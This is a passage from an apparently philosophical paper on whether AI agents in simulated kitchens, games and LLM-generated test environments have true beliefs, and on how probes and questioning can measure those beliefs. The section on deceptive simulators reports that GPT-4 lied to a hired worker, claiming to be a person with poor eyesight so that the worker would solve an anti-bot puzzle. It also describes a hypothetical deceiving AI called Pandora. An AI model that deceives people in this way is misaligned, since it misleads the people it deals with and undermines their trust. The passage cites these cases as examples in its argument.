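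Some of B's beliefs about items found only in the test concern files, which, unlike the objects in the kitchen, are digital even outside a simulation. A spreadsheet in a test is therefore a real spreadsheet, while a simulated cup may not be a cup. B can count the spreadsheet's rows, sort them and save the result exactly as it would at a real company. So B can have many literally true beliefs about the files without any change in what its words mean.

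The company described in the files does not exist, so nobody owes anyone 18,200 euros. The name "Tallowmere" might refer to nothing, to a fictional company or to a collection of records on the tester's computer. Which of these it refers to affects whether B's belief about the debt is false or neither true nor false. The belief is not true in any of these cases, because B learned the words "company" and "owes" from writing about actual businesses.

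A lifetime in such tests might not help either. Agent A can be right about simulated cups because its concept of a cup has few requirements. But a debt depends on people who accept it. If only a script answers for Calder, nobody wants the invoice paid, as with the scripted figure at A's kitchen table. Even an agent that had never known anything except Tallowmere would be wrong to think that somebody wanted it paid.

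So B is mostly right about the files and mostly wrong about the business it thinks it is helping. If B instead mistook a real company's systems for a test, it could still read every file correctly but wrongly conclude that the debts in them were invented.

### Whether training in simulators could change what B means

Suppose B's developers now train it for months in simulated kitchens. Chalmers reports that theories of mental content increasingly combine the principle that a state represents what it carries information about with the principle that it represents what it guides behavior toward. During this training, B's internal state for "cup" would be active when a simulated cup was in view and would guide the gripper toward that cup. Both principles would then support the view that the state represents the simulated cup, at least while B was in the simulated kitchen.

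But Oscar's word changed its meaning partly because everyone around him already used "water" for XYZ. B has no such community in the kitchen. Its users still mean physical cups when they say "cup", and so did the millions of people B learned the word from. If B defers to those people about what the word means, contact with simulated cups may not be enough to change its meaning. Sanford Goldberg, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his guidelines, interprets a speaker's words in relation to the current environment by default. One reason for an exception is that the speaker is reporting a particular event from before the switch. Goldberg gives such a reason more weight if the speaker, on learning of the switch, would reject the interpretation that fits the new environment.

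If someone told B that the kitchen was simulated, B might say that there had never been a cup on the table, or that cups turn out to be made of bits. The first answer seems much more likely from a model that learned to talk from human writing, and it would suggest that B's "cup" still referred to physical cups. Agent A has no human vocabulary, so learning about the simulator would give it no similar reason to take back its beliefs.

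B might not need a new meaning for "cup". Its training text includes people talking about video games, where a player can say that the cup is on the table without being confused. If B knows that the kitchen is simulated, it can use the word this way from the first day, and what it says about the cup can be correct. The false beliefs arise when B doesn't know that the kitchen is simulated and uses the word in its ordinary sense.

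Invented companies are even less likely to change the meaning of B's words, because the names differ in each test and B never has long to get used to any one company, such as Tallowmere. Features that stay the same across tests are more likely to change it. Suppose the word "customer" always accompanies a script in thousands of tests, and this eventually changes what B means by it. If B then worked for an actual shop, it would use the new meaning there and, like Agent A in its first physical kitchen, start out wrong about the people there.

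## Partial and deceptive simulations

Chalmers's argument that a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation is mostly right works best if the simulation is fairly complete. Actual simulators leave out a lot, and an agent can be wrong about whatever is missing even if it has spent its whole life in the simulation. Agent A is hardly affected because nearly all its beliefs are about things in the kitchen, which the simulator computes, but an agent that knew of a wider world could be wrong about more.

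Suppose that Agent D, like A, has only ever had simulated input, but its kitchen also has a window, a television and visitors. D has learned a language from the visitors, believes that the street outside leads to a station, and has watched many programs about a city called Pellam. Suppose also that simulation realism is true. A simulated street is then enough to make D's beliefs about the street true, but the simulation has to include one.

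### What a simulator can leave out

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers judges an incomplete simulation by comparing it with an equally incomplete physical world. If creators had made only one part of the physical world, people there would be right about what was nearby and wrong about what was farther away. He thinks the same holds for people in a simulation of that part.

The simplest case is a simulation of a fixed local area. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, only California is simulated, and a driver who heads for Nevada finds the road closed for repair. If D's simulator computes only the kitchen, D is right about the table but wrong about the station and about Pellam, which exists only as television pictures. The designers have to keep D indoors, or it will find the edge of the simulation.

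A simulator can avoid this problem by adding places when the inhabitant goes to them. The people running it then have to keep a database of everything they have settled so far and invent new details that fit. Chalmers points out that this is easier to set up than a complete simulation but takes constant work, whereas a complete simulation, once started, runs on its own. Suppose D is sitting in the kitchen and believes that Pellam has a cathedral. The belief is false at that point. If D takes the train there and the simulator adds a cathedral, the belief becomes true, but D will still be wrong to think the cathedral was there last week.

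A simulator can take similar shortcuts with time. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers describes a bowl of ice that melts over a day while nobody watches. The simulator may need only a simple model that gives the water's final temperature. If D comes back and finds water, D is right to believe that the bowl held ice yesterday and holds water now. But if D also believes that a last sliver of ice floated there at some point, nothing in the simulator makes that belief true. Chalmers thinks such shortcuts are riskier for events like hurricanes, which leave traces that people could later analyze.

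A third kind of simulation contains only large-scale objects. It represents a table's shape, position and color, and the book on top of it, but no particles. Chalmers compares this to a physical world where tables are fundamental. A physicist in that world would have many false beliefs, but a cook would have few. If the visitors taught D some chemistry, its beliefs about the molecules in its tea would be false, but its beliefs about the tea itself would still be true.

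The last case is chaos, where experiences have no cause but, by an enormous coincidence, are as orderly as ordinary ones. D would seem to see a cup, reach for it and feel it, but nothing would connect the sight of the cup to the feel of it. Chalmers concludes that there would be no external objects and that most beliefs about them would be false. An engineer couldn't build this case exactly, because any device that sent D its input would be a cause. The nearest thing would be a noise generator that happened to produce pictures of a kitchen. The chance of it producing any particular 64-by-64-pixel image with 256 shades of gray is 1 in 256^4096, or about 1 in 10^9864.

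### Why only chaos threatens everything

Chalmers calls a skeptical hypothesis global if accepting it would undercut all of a person's positive beliefs about the external world. The chaos hypothesis is the only one of his cases that clearly qualifies. In the others, D's experiences of the cup have a common source, and something explains why they fit together. He suggests that any reasonable explanation of the order in our experience guarantees that some of our beliefs about the world are true.

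He applies this to Descartes's evil demon. If the demon works out an entire world in its head to decide what to show its victim, that world exists and consists of the demon's thoughts. If it works out only the victim's neighborhood, only that neighborhood exists. Someone who has always been dreaming is in the same position, except that part of their own mind plays the demon's role.

Chalmers's suggestion may be too permissive. *AI in a vat* describes a machine that keeps only a record of past actions and inputs. This machine would explain why D's experiences are orderly, but it is unclear whether it contains anything that D's belief about the cup could refer to. So the explanation may also have to include something that does what D takes the cup to do.

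In *The Truman Show*, a man has lived since birth on a television set, surrounded by actors, without knowing it. Chalmers thinks this situation is worse than the one in *The Matrix*, though people often think the reverse. Someone who has always been in a complete matrix is right about most things, while Truman is right about the chairs in front of him but badly wrong about whatever lies beyond the set. Chalmers says that we would soon get used to learning we were in a matrix, but might go insane if we learned we were in Truman's position.

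This comparison is convincing partly because everything on Truman's set is physical. His chairs are ordinary chairs and his neighbors have minds, but he is wrong about what they feel and why they are there. A robot in a physical test kitchen staffed by actors could likewise have more false beliefs than A has in its simulator.

### Schwitzgebel's size question

In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, written for a journal symposium on Chalmers's book *Reality+*, Schwitzgebel (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a large simulation would leave most of our beliefs true. He then asks how confident we should be that a simulation containing us would be large. He calls a simulation epistemically catastrophic if it is so small that a substantial share of everyday beliefs are false or about nothing. It could be small in space (for example, only one city), in time (created ten years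 ago or about to end), or in population (most of the apparent people lack conscious experience).

Schwitzgebel's main example is a city that has existed for a hundred years with nothing beyond it. Its residents have real conversations in real rooms. Anyone who travels past the edge stops existing and later reappears with false memories of a trip, and all news from elsewhere is fake. He also imagines a few dozen people in a room listening to a philosophy talk, in a simulation that lasts only as long as the talk. Someone may check the sports results on a phone, but those would probably be easy to fake for a few minutes. Schwitzgebel concludes that whatever probability we give to being in a simulation, a substantial part of it should go to small ones. He suggests 10, 50 or 90 percent as possible shares, without choosing among them.

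Chalmers replies that something has to produce people's memories. Suppose he is in a simulation of only New York and remembers a long video call yesterday with Schwitzgebel in California. The simulation had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the call, and a crude model would be easy to detect. If that took something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel, the same is true for everyone else outside the city whom New Yorkers talk to at length. Those people mention friends of their own, who also appear on video, so the simulation of one city soon has to include billions of people.

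Language models might be an easier way to produce the other half. Schwitzgebel had helped build a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people couldn't tell short samples of its text from Dennett's own. Chalmers answers that a model good enough for long video calls would itself be a high-grade simulation of a person, even if it simulated behavior and not a brain. At worst, he says, we would be wrong about whether the people on our screens had minds.

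Chalmers's argument about memories is fairly strong for people, who remember a great deal and can compare their memories, but much weaker for AI systems. Nobody had to simulate the years that the Smallville agents' biographies describe. Memories do need a source, as Chalmers says, but a language agent's can come from human writing, and the simulation can be as small as one room.

Schwitzgebel has another way to keep the simulation small. The simulators can repair any inconsistencies that residents notice and rewrite everyone's memories. Chalmers regards this as mind control, which he wants to consider separately because it doesn't require a simulation. Someone could also tamper with the memory of a person in the physical world, and even make them doubt that two plus three is five. He also sets aside the case of a person who lives out a script, with matching films and tightly controlled choices,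 because such a life isn't really life in a simulation.

The distinction is reasonable. If a technician adds a false memory to a robot's files, the robot will have a false belief in either kind of kitchen. But in practice the two threats are harder to separate for AI, because the developer who runs the simulator can often edit the agent's memory too. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, makes a similar point about people. He thinks simulators, if there are any, are as likely as not to resemble the aliens in the film *Dark City*, who keep replacing the residents' memories. Chalmers denies that suspecting a simulation gives us reason to distrust our memories in general.

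### Counting the people in large and small simulations

Small simulations are cheaper, so there may be far more of them. Chalmers replies that a large one contains far more people. Let r be the number of tiny simulations for every large one, t the number of people in a tiny one, and L the number in a large one. If someone in a simulation is equally likely to be any of these people, the chance that they are in a tiny one is

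P(tiny) = r·t / (r·t + L).

Suppose there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people. The chance that a randomly chosen simulated person is in a one-person simulation is then 1,000,000 / 1,001,000,000, or about one in a thousand, because a thousand times more people live in the large simulations. The chances of being in each kind are equal only when there are a billion one-person simulations for every large one.

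Schwitzgebel accepts that the number of people matters but says that the resources a simulation needs might matter a great deal too. Chalmers answers that the million-to-one ratio already allows for this. He is right, but his argument then depends entirely on a ratio that nobody knows. If simulators devoted equal resources to tiny and large simulations, the number of people in each kind would depend only on the resources needed per person. A person alone in a room might need few resources because there is no ocean to compute, or many because their memories have to be made specially.

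Counting people is also a much weaker argument against Schwitzgebel's city than against a room. If a city has a million people and a planet has a billion, someone is as likely to live in a city as on a planet when there are a thousand cities for every planet. Chalmers therefore needs his argument about memories to rule out cities, and can rely on the count only for very small simulations. But he could have counted minutes of experience instead of people, which would give tiny simulations even less weight, because a life of 80 years lasts about eight million times as long as one of five minutes.

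Chalmers doesn't much trust the result. He is inclined to think that a simulation containing us would be large, partly because scientists would have clearer reasons to make one. But he allows at least a one-in-ten chance that it would be small, which Schwitzgebel considers substantial. In the formula, one in ten corresponds to about 111 million one-person simulations for every planet of a billion people. The two philosophers end up disagreeing more about how worried to be than about the probabilities.

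Chalmers uses the same numbers in replying to the philosopher Grace Helton, who worries about simulations in which only one person is conscious and the others are mindless. Simulators might prefer these because they require fewer resources or cause less suffering. Even if there were a million of them for every simulation with a billion conscious people, the larger simulation would contain a thousand times more conscious people than the million combined.

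The count gives the opposite result for AI systems with simulated input, which are all in small simulations because nobody has built one containing billions of minds. Schwitzgebel notes that people today run many small scenarios as games and research projects, and that planet-sized simulations, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate. It remains uncertain how many of an AI system's beliefs are about things that its small simulation omits.

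### Deceptive simulators

Schneider's *Illusory world skepticism* describes a superintelligent AI, Pandora, that builds a simulated world to deceive its inhabitants. Pandora gives the world laws of nature unlike those outside, a fake history and an invented religion, then fills the simulated internet with AI systems that spread disinformation. Schneider agrees with Chalmers that a simulated world can be real in the sense that its objects exist, but argues that it can still be an illusion if its maker sets out to deceive on a large scale. She doesn't count physicists' simulations of particle collisions at CERN as illusory, because their designers aim for accuracy.

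Schneider argues that a deceptive simulation is a serious possibility. First, the most advanced civilizations are likely to be much older than ours and to consist of AI, so an AI would be the most likely builder of a simulated universe. Second, AI systems can deceive. In one test, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Schneider says that if we are in a simulation, the chance that it is deceptive may be below ten percent, but is too high to dismiss.

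Chalmers replies that intending to deceive people doesn't guarantee success. If the machines in *The Matrix* think they have tricked people into falsely believing that tables exist, they have made a philosophical mistake, because tables do exist. He treats Pandora's laws the same way. The inhabitants' beliefs about gravity are about their own world, so they can be true even if nothing outside it falls that way.

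Pandora's other tricks deceive people more effectively. The fake history makes beliefs about the past false, as it would in any world that started recently with its records already in place. The disinformation makes people wrong about many particular things, as it does in our world. Chalmers accepts that a simulation could be full of such local errors, but says he has no clear picture of how anyone could deceive its inhabitants about everything.

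An example from D's kitchen suggests why this would be hard. Suppose the simulator always draws the cup 20 centimeters to the left of where the gripper can touch it. D misses the cup at first, but if D can learn, it soon corrects for the gap, and its beliefs about the cup's location become accurate again. To keep D wrong, the simulator would have to keep changing the gap, and D would probably stop trusting what it saw. A deceiver has to make the input regular enough for D to form beliefs, but D's beliefs about those regularities can then be true.

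D is easier to deceive about things it can't check. A hidden routine could delete the contents of a cupboard whenever D closed the door and restore them just before D opened it again. D would then be wrong about what was in the cupboard almost all day and never find out. An honest programmer might write the same routine to save memory. The maker's intentions, which are central to Schneider's definition, are therefore a poor guide to how many of D's beliefs are false, because someone trying to deceive D may fail, while a programmer who only wants to save money may mislead D about most of the world.

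### Simulators in use for AI

The physics engines behind simulated kitchens for robots leave out almost everything except the room. They do store what is out of view, so a cup in a closed cupboard still has coordinates, and if something knocks the cupboard over, the engine can compute where the cup lands. But the kitchen has no past before the trial began. A dent in the kettle may suggest that someone once dropped it, when an artist drew the dent. There is usually no street outside and nobody with a mind in the room, and the kitchen's future may last only a few minutes, until the program resets everything.

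Developers also train and test agents in games made for people. A game world usually has more places and characters than a robot kitchen, but its designers still face the problem Schwitzgebel describes, that larger worlds take more resources to simulate. According to PC Gamer's *SimCity's city size restriction explained as a necessary performance trade-off*, SimCity's makers kept its cities fairly small so that ordinary computers could simulate them in busy detail. Daniel Reynolds observes in *Virtual-World Naturalism* that game worlds necessarily have outer boundaries because people construct them.

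Games also contain false claims about their own worlds. Red Blob Games (2013) gives the example of Stormwind City in *World of Warcraft*, for which a fan encyclopedia lists a population of 200,000. A player who walks around the city sees fewer than 100 buildings and people. An agent that believed the listed figure would be wrong even if Stormwind were the only city it had ever known. The game's written history is also false, because nobody simulated the wars it describes. Some of the characters have minds, because other players control them, but the shopkeepers follow scripts.

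A learned world model is a neural network that has learned, often from video, to predict what an agent will see next. In a common design, it takes the recent images and the agent's action and produces the next image, so it replaces both the dynamics model f and the appearance model g and needs no list of objects. If D puts a cup in a cupboard and closes the door, the cup's location is recorded only in the earlier images or in whatever the network has retained from them. Once that information is gone, the network may generate a cup, a plate or an empty shelf when D opens the door. D's belief that the cup was there all along then isn't true, even if a cup happens to appear. Designers can fix this by giving the network a lasting map of the scene, which makes it more like a physics engine.

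It is less clear whether such a model contains a cup even while D is looking at one. If some pattern inside the network keeps track of the cup and determines how it moves when D pushes it, someone who thinks virtual objects are digital can say that this pattern is the cup. If the network only continues the picture plausibly, the result is closer to a film, except that D's actions change it. The answer may differ between networks.

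A tester can also have a language model write the results of an agent's actions instead of carrying them out. Suppose Agent B gets a version of the Tallowmere test that has no files. B asks how many rows the spreadsheet has, and a second language model answers 212. In the original test, B could be right about the number of rows because there was a spreadsheet, but here there is only text that mentions one. If B asks to see row 90, the model makes it up, much as the extendible simulation builds Pellam when D arrives. The only record of the spreadsheet is the conversation so far, and if the model isn't consistent with it, the answer may be 208 the next time B asks.

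Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* draw a similar distinction between text adventures and novels. The early computer game *Colossal Cave Adventure* describes everything in words, but it keeps its objects in a database and responds to the player, so Chalmers thinks it contains a genuine virtual world. A novel usually doesn't contain one, and its author often has something more like a script. But an author who works out a whole interactive world in their head may give its events the limited reality of events in a dream. A language model that invents B's spreadsheet could be like either kind of author, depending on how much it works out beyond the words it sends.

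If language models have minds, such a model might also supply a mind, but probably not the right one. When B reads an email from the finance director, Ines Calder, the model that wrote it may want something or may only be playing a character who does, but either way Calder does not want the invoice paid.

The usual differences, to which there are many exceptions, are:

| Simulator | Things out of view | A past before the start | Distant places | Other minds |
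|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Stored | None | None | Usually none |
| Game world | Often stored, sometimes simplified or deleted | Written, not simulated | Some, up to an edge | Other players, if there are any |
| Learned world model | Only what the network retains | None | Invented when the agent arrives | Probably none |
| Tool results from a language model | Only what the conversation settles | Described, not simulated | Described on request | Possibly the model, but not the characters it writes |

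The last column is the hardest to fix with more computing power, because copying a visitor's behavior more closely may not give the visitor a mind. The truth of some beliefs depends on minds as well as objects. *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life* (Helton, 2023) gives the example of a woman who knows that she and her boyfriend sat on a rock together and enjoyed the sunrise. If the boyfriend had no mind, she could still be right about the rock and the sunrise, but she would be wrong that he enjoyed it.

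### A ledger of 100 beliefs

To see how such omissions add up, suppose we list 100 of D's beliefs and sort them by subject. Agent E has lived in the same kitchen but spent more time watching the news and talking to visitors. The numbers are illustrative, and each belief counts once.

| What the beliefs are about | Agent D | Agent E | What makes them untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things in view | 30 | 10 | Chaos |
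| Things in closed cupboards | 10 | 5 | No stored state for things out of view |
| Places beyond the kitchen | 20 | 35 | A simulation of only the kitchen |
| Events before the simulation began | 15 | 20 | A recent start with a made-up past |
| What the visitors think and want | 15 | 25 | Scripted visitors |
| What things consist of | 10 | 5 | No microscopic detail |

If n_k is the number of beliefs about subject k, and m_k is the share of them that the simulator makes untrue, the total number of untrue beliefs is

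F = Σ n_k · m_k.

A typical physics engine has no microscopic detail, so 10 of D's beliefs are untrue. If it also computes only the kitchen, 30 are untrue. If the simulation also began this morning, 45 are untrue, and D is still mostly right. If the visitors are scripted too, 60 are untrue and D is mostly wrong, although it is still right about everything it can see and everything in the cupboards. No three omissions make more than half of D's beliefs untrue, because the three largest, which concern distant places, the past and other minds, make exactly 50 untrue.

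If the simulator leaves out only what is outside the kitchen and the kitchen's past, 55 of E's beliefs are untrue, even if every visitor has a mind. E does worse than D because it has more beliefs about things the simulator leaves out, not because its senses are worse or the simulator is different.

Omissions can also be partial. If real people control half of the visitors and scripts control the rest, m_k for beliefs about minds might be about one half. D's total in the fourth step would then be 52.5 instead of 60. That is too close to 50 to support a firm claim that D was mostly wrong, especially since someone else could have listed more beliefs about the cupboards.

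Of 100 beliefs Agent A holds, perhaps 85 are about things in view and 15 are about the cupboards. The simulation has no street, past, people or atoms, but this makes none of A's beliefs false, because A has no beliefs about them. Even a simulator that discarded whatever was out of view would make only the 15 beliefs about the cupboards false. So the crudest simulators in use may make few of the simplest agents' beliefs false.

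The ledger doesn't work for Agent B, whose beliefs about distant cities are about actual cities. Leaving those cities out of the simulation doesn't make the beliefs false.

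## How to test whether a system's beliefs are true

When we tallied Agent D's 100 beliefs, we assumed that we already knew what D believed. An experimenter testing an actual system has to find the states that act as beliefs, work out what those states are about, and then compare them with the facts of the relevant world. For Agent A, this means finding the activity in its network that tracks the cup, deciding whether that activity represents a simulated cup or a china one, and then checking the simulator's state if the cup is simulated or the server room if it is china.

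Engineers have fairly good tools for finding belief-like states and nearly perfect tools for checking the facts inside a simulator. Working out what the states are about is much harder.

### Why looking inside the system is not enough

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the cup is on the table or wanting it to be there. Knowing that the concepts "cup" and "table" are active isn't enough to tell these attitudes apart, because both concepts could be active in either case. His long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of what a system believes and wants. An entry for Agent A might be "Judgment, confidence 0.9: the cup is on the table."

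If semantic externalism is true, nobody could reliably write that entry from the network alone. Suppose that, by an unlikely coincidence, training left Agents A and C with identical networks. A purely internal test would produce the same log for both. But if anchoring works as Chalmers says, A's "cup" is about simulated cups and C's is about physical ones. This difference makes A right and C wrong, and the log would not record it.

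Chalmers suggests several ways to deal with this. The interpreter could use facts about both the environment and the network. Or the log could record only narrow content, the part of a thought's content that depends on inner states alone. When facts about the environment are missing, the log could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Narrow content is convenient, but it would change the verdict on Agent C. "The cup-like thing around here is on the table-like thing" may be true of the simulated kitchen, so C would be right by this standard even if its belief about a cup were false.

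Facts about a person's environment are hard to collect because nobody has a complete record of what caused the person to form their concepts. A developer can keep such a record for an agent trained in a simulator. It might show that simulated cups activated A's "cup" state four million times and china cups never did. The record would contain all the facts needed to apply any theory of reference, but it wouldn't establish which theory is correct.

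### Settling puzzles about reference in virtual worlds

*Computational Thought Experiments* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such complete records to study philosophers' puzzles about reference. In its method, virtual-world cognitive science, researchers build agents with simulated bodies, put them in a world whose facts the researchers chose, and watch how the agents' representations develop.

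Oved and colleagues give the example of a simulated toddler, Abby, who hears coyotes at night and opens a mental file for what she takes to be a monster. At the zoo the next day she sees coyotes, doesn't connect them with the noise, and opens another file for what she takes to be a sweet kind of dog. Later she sees wolves on television and adds them to the zoo file. It is hard to say whether Abby believes that coyotes are monsters. They compare her to Saul Kripke's Pierre, who thinks that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is ugly, without realizing that they are the same city.

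They think there is no need to answer. From a god's-eye view, a researcher can describe each of Abby's files, what caused it and how well it helps her deal with animals and people, without deciding whether any file is "the concept of a coyote". This describes Abby's confusion well and provides excellent evidence about reference, but by design it leaves reference undecided, so it doesn't tell us which of her beliefs are true. If the zoo file says that these animals have skinny legs, whether that is true depends on whether the file is about coyotes, wolves or both.

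Oved and colleagues also say that a brain in a vat can have meaningful thoughts if it treats its sensations as coming from outside and tries to explain them with a model of an external world. They deny that language models do this, so on their view Agent B would have no beliefs to test. Many other researchers look for such a model inside language models and robot policies.

### Reading the environment from a network

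A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact about the environment from a network's internal activity. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used probes on OpenVLA, a robot model that had learned from nearly a million demonstrations on physical robots and then received further training for a simulator. In ten simulated tasks, similar to the case of the cup on the table, the model had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate.

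At each time step, they recorded the activity h in each of the model's 33 layers, together with the truth or falsity of up to 224 statements about the objects, such as that the bowl was on the plate. The probe for a layer computed

ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

where W and b are numbers that the probe learns and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry in ŷ is the estimated probability that one statement is true. In most layers, the probes were right more than 90 percent of the time.

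However, the task was easy for the probes, because most objects hardly moved. Lu and colleagues had to drop the relation "on the table" because it almost never changed, so a probe could have scored well by always giving the same answer. They also collected only successful runs, so they had little chance of finding a false belief in the model.

A high score also doesn't show which bowls the model's states are about. OpenVLA has a past like Agent C's, with some later training in simulation, and the same internal state could track a physical bowl in a laboratory and a simulated one in the simulation. An experimenter who labels the activity with facts from the simulator has already assumed that it should be compared with those facts. Agents A and C could both score 95 percent in the simulated kitchen, even if A's beliefs were true and C's were false.

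Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across different subjects, and the system should use it. They show why accuracy isn't enough with probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. The probes were right about common facts more than 80 percent of the time, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time once the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so they weren't detecting what the model took to be true.

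The accuracy standard requires a candidate state to be mostly true on questions that the system should get right, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to Davidson's principle of charity. If we applied this standard to every subject, we could never discover that a system's beliefs were mostly false, because we would refuse to call them beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs only as a starting point, and expect to look for systematic errors once the method works. In a simulator, one could train a probe on objects in plain view and then use it on objects behind a closed door, where the agent is more likely to be wrong.

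### Changing what a network represents

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so experimenters change the network's activity and check whether its behavior changes to match. The best-known case is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains how researchers altered this network's activity until a probe decoded a board with one square changed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

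Results for language models acting as agents are less clear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes drawn in text, from 7 to 15 squares wide. A probe used to read what was on each square from the model's activity was correct about 70 percent of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it was much vaguer about walls.

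They then compared the model's moves with the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the actual maze, an average of 57.9 percent would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This doesn't establish that the model often acted sensibly on false beliefs, because some of the map's errors are probably the probe's rather than the model's. Averaged over the maze sizes, about 87 percent of the model's moves were right for the actual maze, but only 82.5 percent were right for the decoded map. If the map had captured everything the model believed, we would expect the model's moves to fit the map at least as well as the maze.

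When Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity with activity from an altered maze, its choices changed only if they replaced it in all layers at once. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also had trouble changing the same model's choices, in a maze with a key and a locked door. When they pushed its activity toward a particular move, it chose that move 3.6 percent of the time, as often as after a random push of the same size.

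Changing the model's written reasoning worked much better than editing its internal activity. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the right move, the model switched to that move in every case where its confidence in its eventual choice had been below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where it had been at least 95 percent. They point out that the failed edits to the activity don't show that the model doesn't use what the probe reads, since the relevant information may be spread over more of the network than they changed.

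### Asking the agent and watching what it does

An agent's actions are an unreliable test of its beliefs, because an agent can have true beliefs and still act badly. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. The model's preferred move changed during reasoning on 682 occasions, but the accuracy of its reports about the maze changed on only 14 of them.

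Actions also reveal beliefs only when those beliefs affect what the agent should do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that one can recover an approximate model of the world from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, even if the agent sees only part of that world. But it also describes an exception in which every state of the world looks the same to the agent. The agent's best choices then may not depend on how the world changes, so we can't use them to infer what it believes about those changes.

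An experimenter can also ask. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, did this with language agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agents experience as text. After a history h of actions and observations, they put a yes-or-no question q to the model and subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". Call the difference s(h, q). Some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened, so they also asked the question with no history, written h₀, and subtracted that result:

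A = y · (s(h, q) − s(h₀, q)).

Here y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A positive A means the agent's belief is true. Suppose the question is whether there is a knife on the counter, and there is one. If s is 0.5 after the agent has looked around but 1.2 without any history, A is −0.7. The agent would still answer "yes", but what it has seen has made it less inclined to, so its belief counts as false under this method.

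Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored something it had just observed. On average, the agents had no strong view before acting, formed a false expectation after acting, and kept it even after the observation contradicted it. When the researchers added a description of the true state, the beliefs became true and the agents completed more tasks. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had made mistakes, so the results don't measure how often agents are wrong, but they show that one can detect a particular false belief in an agent. These errors don't depend on the household being simulated, since an agent could also ignore a knife on a physical counter.

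To get from single beliefs to "mostly true", one needs a way of adding them up. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which has agents write down their beliefs during text-based games, gives a simple rule:

score = (correct + 0.5 × partially correct) / (correct + partially correct + incorrect).

The rule leaves out claims that nobody can verify, which matters a great deal in a small simulation. In the earlier tally, the simulator made 60 of Agent D's 100 beliefs untrue. D scores 0.40 if the judge marks those 60 as incorrect, but 1.00 if the judge marks them as unverifiable because the simulator has no record of a street.

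### Grounded agents

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a formal definition of an agent that is right about the effects of what it does. They suppose that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of how its environment works. Let V be the variables of interest, such as where the cup is and whether it is full. The agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d,

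P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d)).

The left side is the probability that the agent's model gives to each outcome if the agent takes decision d. The right side is the actual probability. Training doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, but Bellot and colleagues think it may be reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment.

Even a perfectly grounded agent can be badly wrong outside its training conditions. In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and each patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. During training, treatment 0 works for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 percent, and the system's model predicts exactly these rates. Then some patients start taking another drug that sets their blood pressure to a value that only two in five patients had before. Treatment 0 now works for 20 percent of these patients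 and treatment 1 for 80 percent, but the system's model may predict 80 percent for treatment 0 and 40 percent for treatment 1. The training data never showed how the other three in five patients would respond at that blood pressure, so very different models fit the data equally well.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out some decisions a grounded agent might make in a changed environment, especially if the new conditions were common during training. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behavior.

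An agent can also be grounded and still be wrong about causes in its own kitchen. Suppose a hidden routine nudges mostly red cups, and Agent A concludes that their color makes them slide. A can't paint cups, so this mistake doesn't affect its predictions about its own actions. The mistake would show up only if somebody painted a white cup red.

Grounding doesn't determine what A's beliefs refer to either. To apply the definition, someone has to match the "cup" variable in A's model with the cup in the simulator. If A's beliefs were about real china cups, they could be false even though every number in its model matched the simulator's.

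### Results that would count for mostly false beliefs

Several results would suggest that an agent's beliefs about its surroundings are mostly false, but some of them are evidence for this only if a particular theory of reference is right.

| Result | Depends on a disputed theory of reference? |
|---|---|
| The agent is wrong about hidden and distant things | Hardly |
| Its input has no common cause | Only slightly |
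| It formed its concepts in another environment | Yes, on anchoring |
| Told of the simulation, it withdraws "there is a cup" | Yes, on whether such reactions show what its words mean |

A tester can check an agent's beliefs about hidden things by comparing them with the simulator's state while the things are hidden, or by asking the agent to predict something that depends on them. For the contents of D's shut cupboard, that could be how hard the cupboard is to push. Asking D what it expects to see when it opens the door isn't enough, because the routine empties the cupboard only while the door is shut, so D's expectations always come true. Failed tests would show that D was mostly wrong only if they covered subjects that make up more than half of its beliefs.

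Failures of this kind count against D's beliefs on almost any theory of what those beliefs are about. If they are about the simulator, nothing in the simulator makes them true. If they are about the outer world, they could be true only by luck, and if they are about nothing, they aren't true. Success is harder to interpret, because accurate predictions about simulated cups don't show that D's beliefs are true unless those beliefs are about simulated cups.

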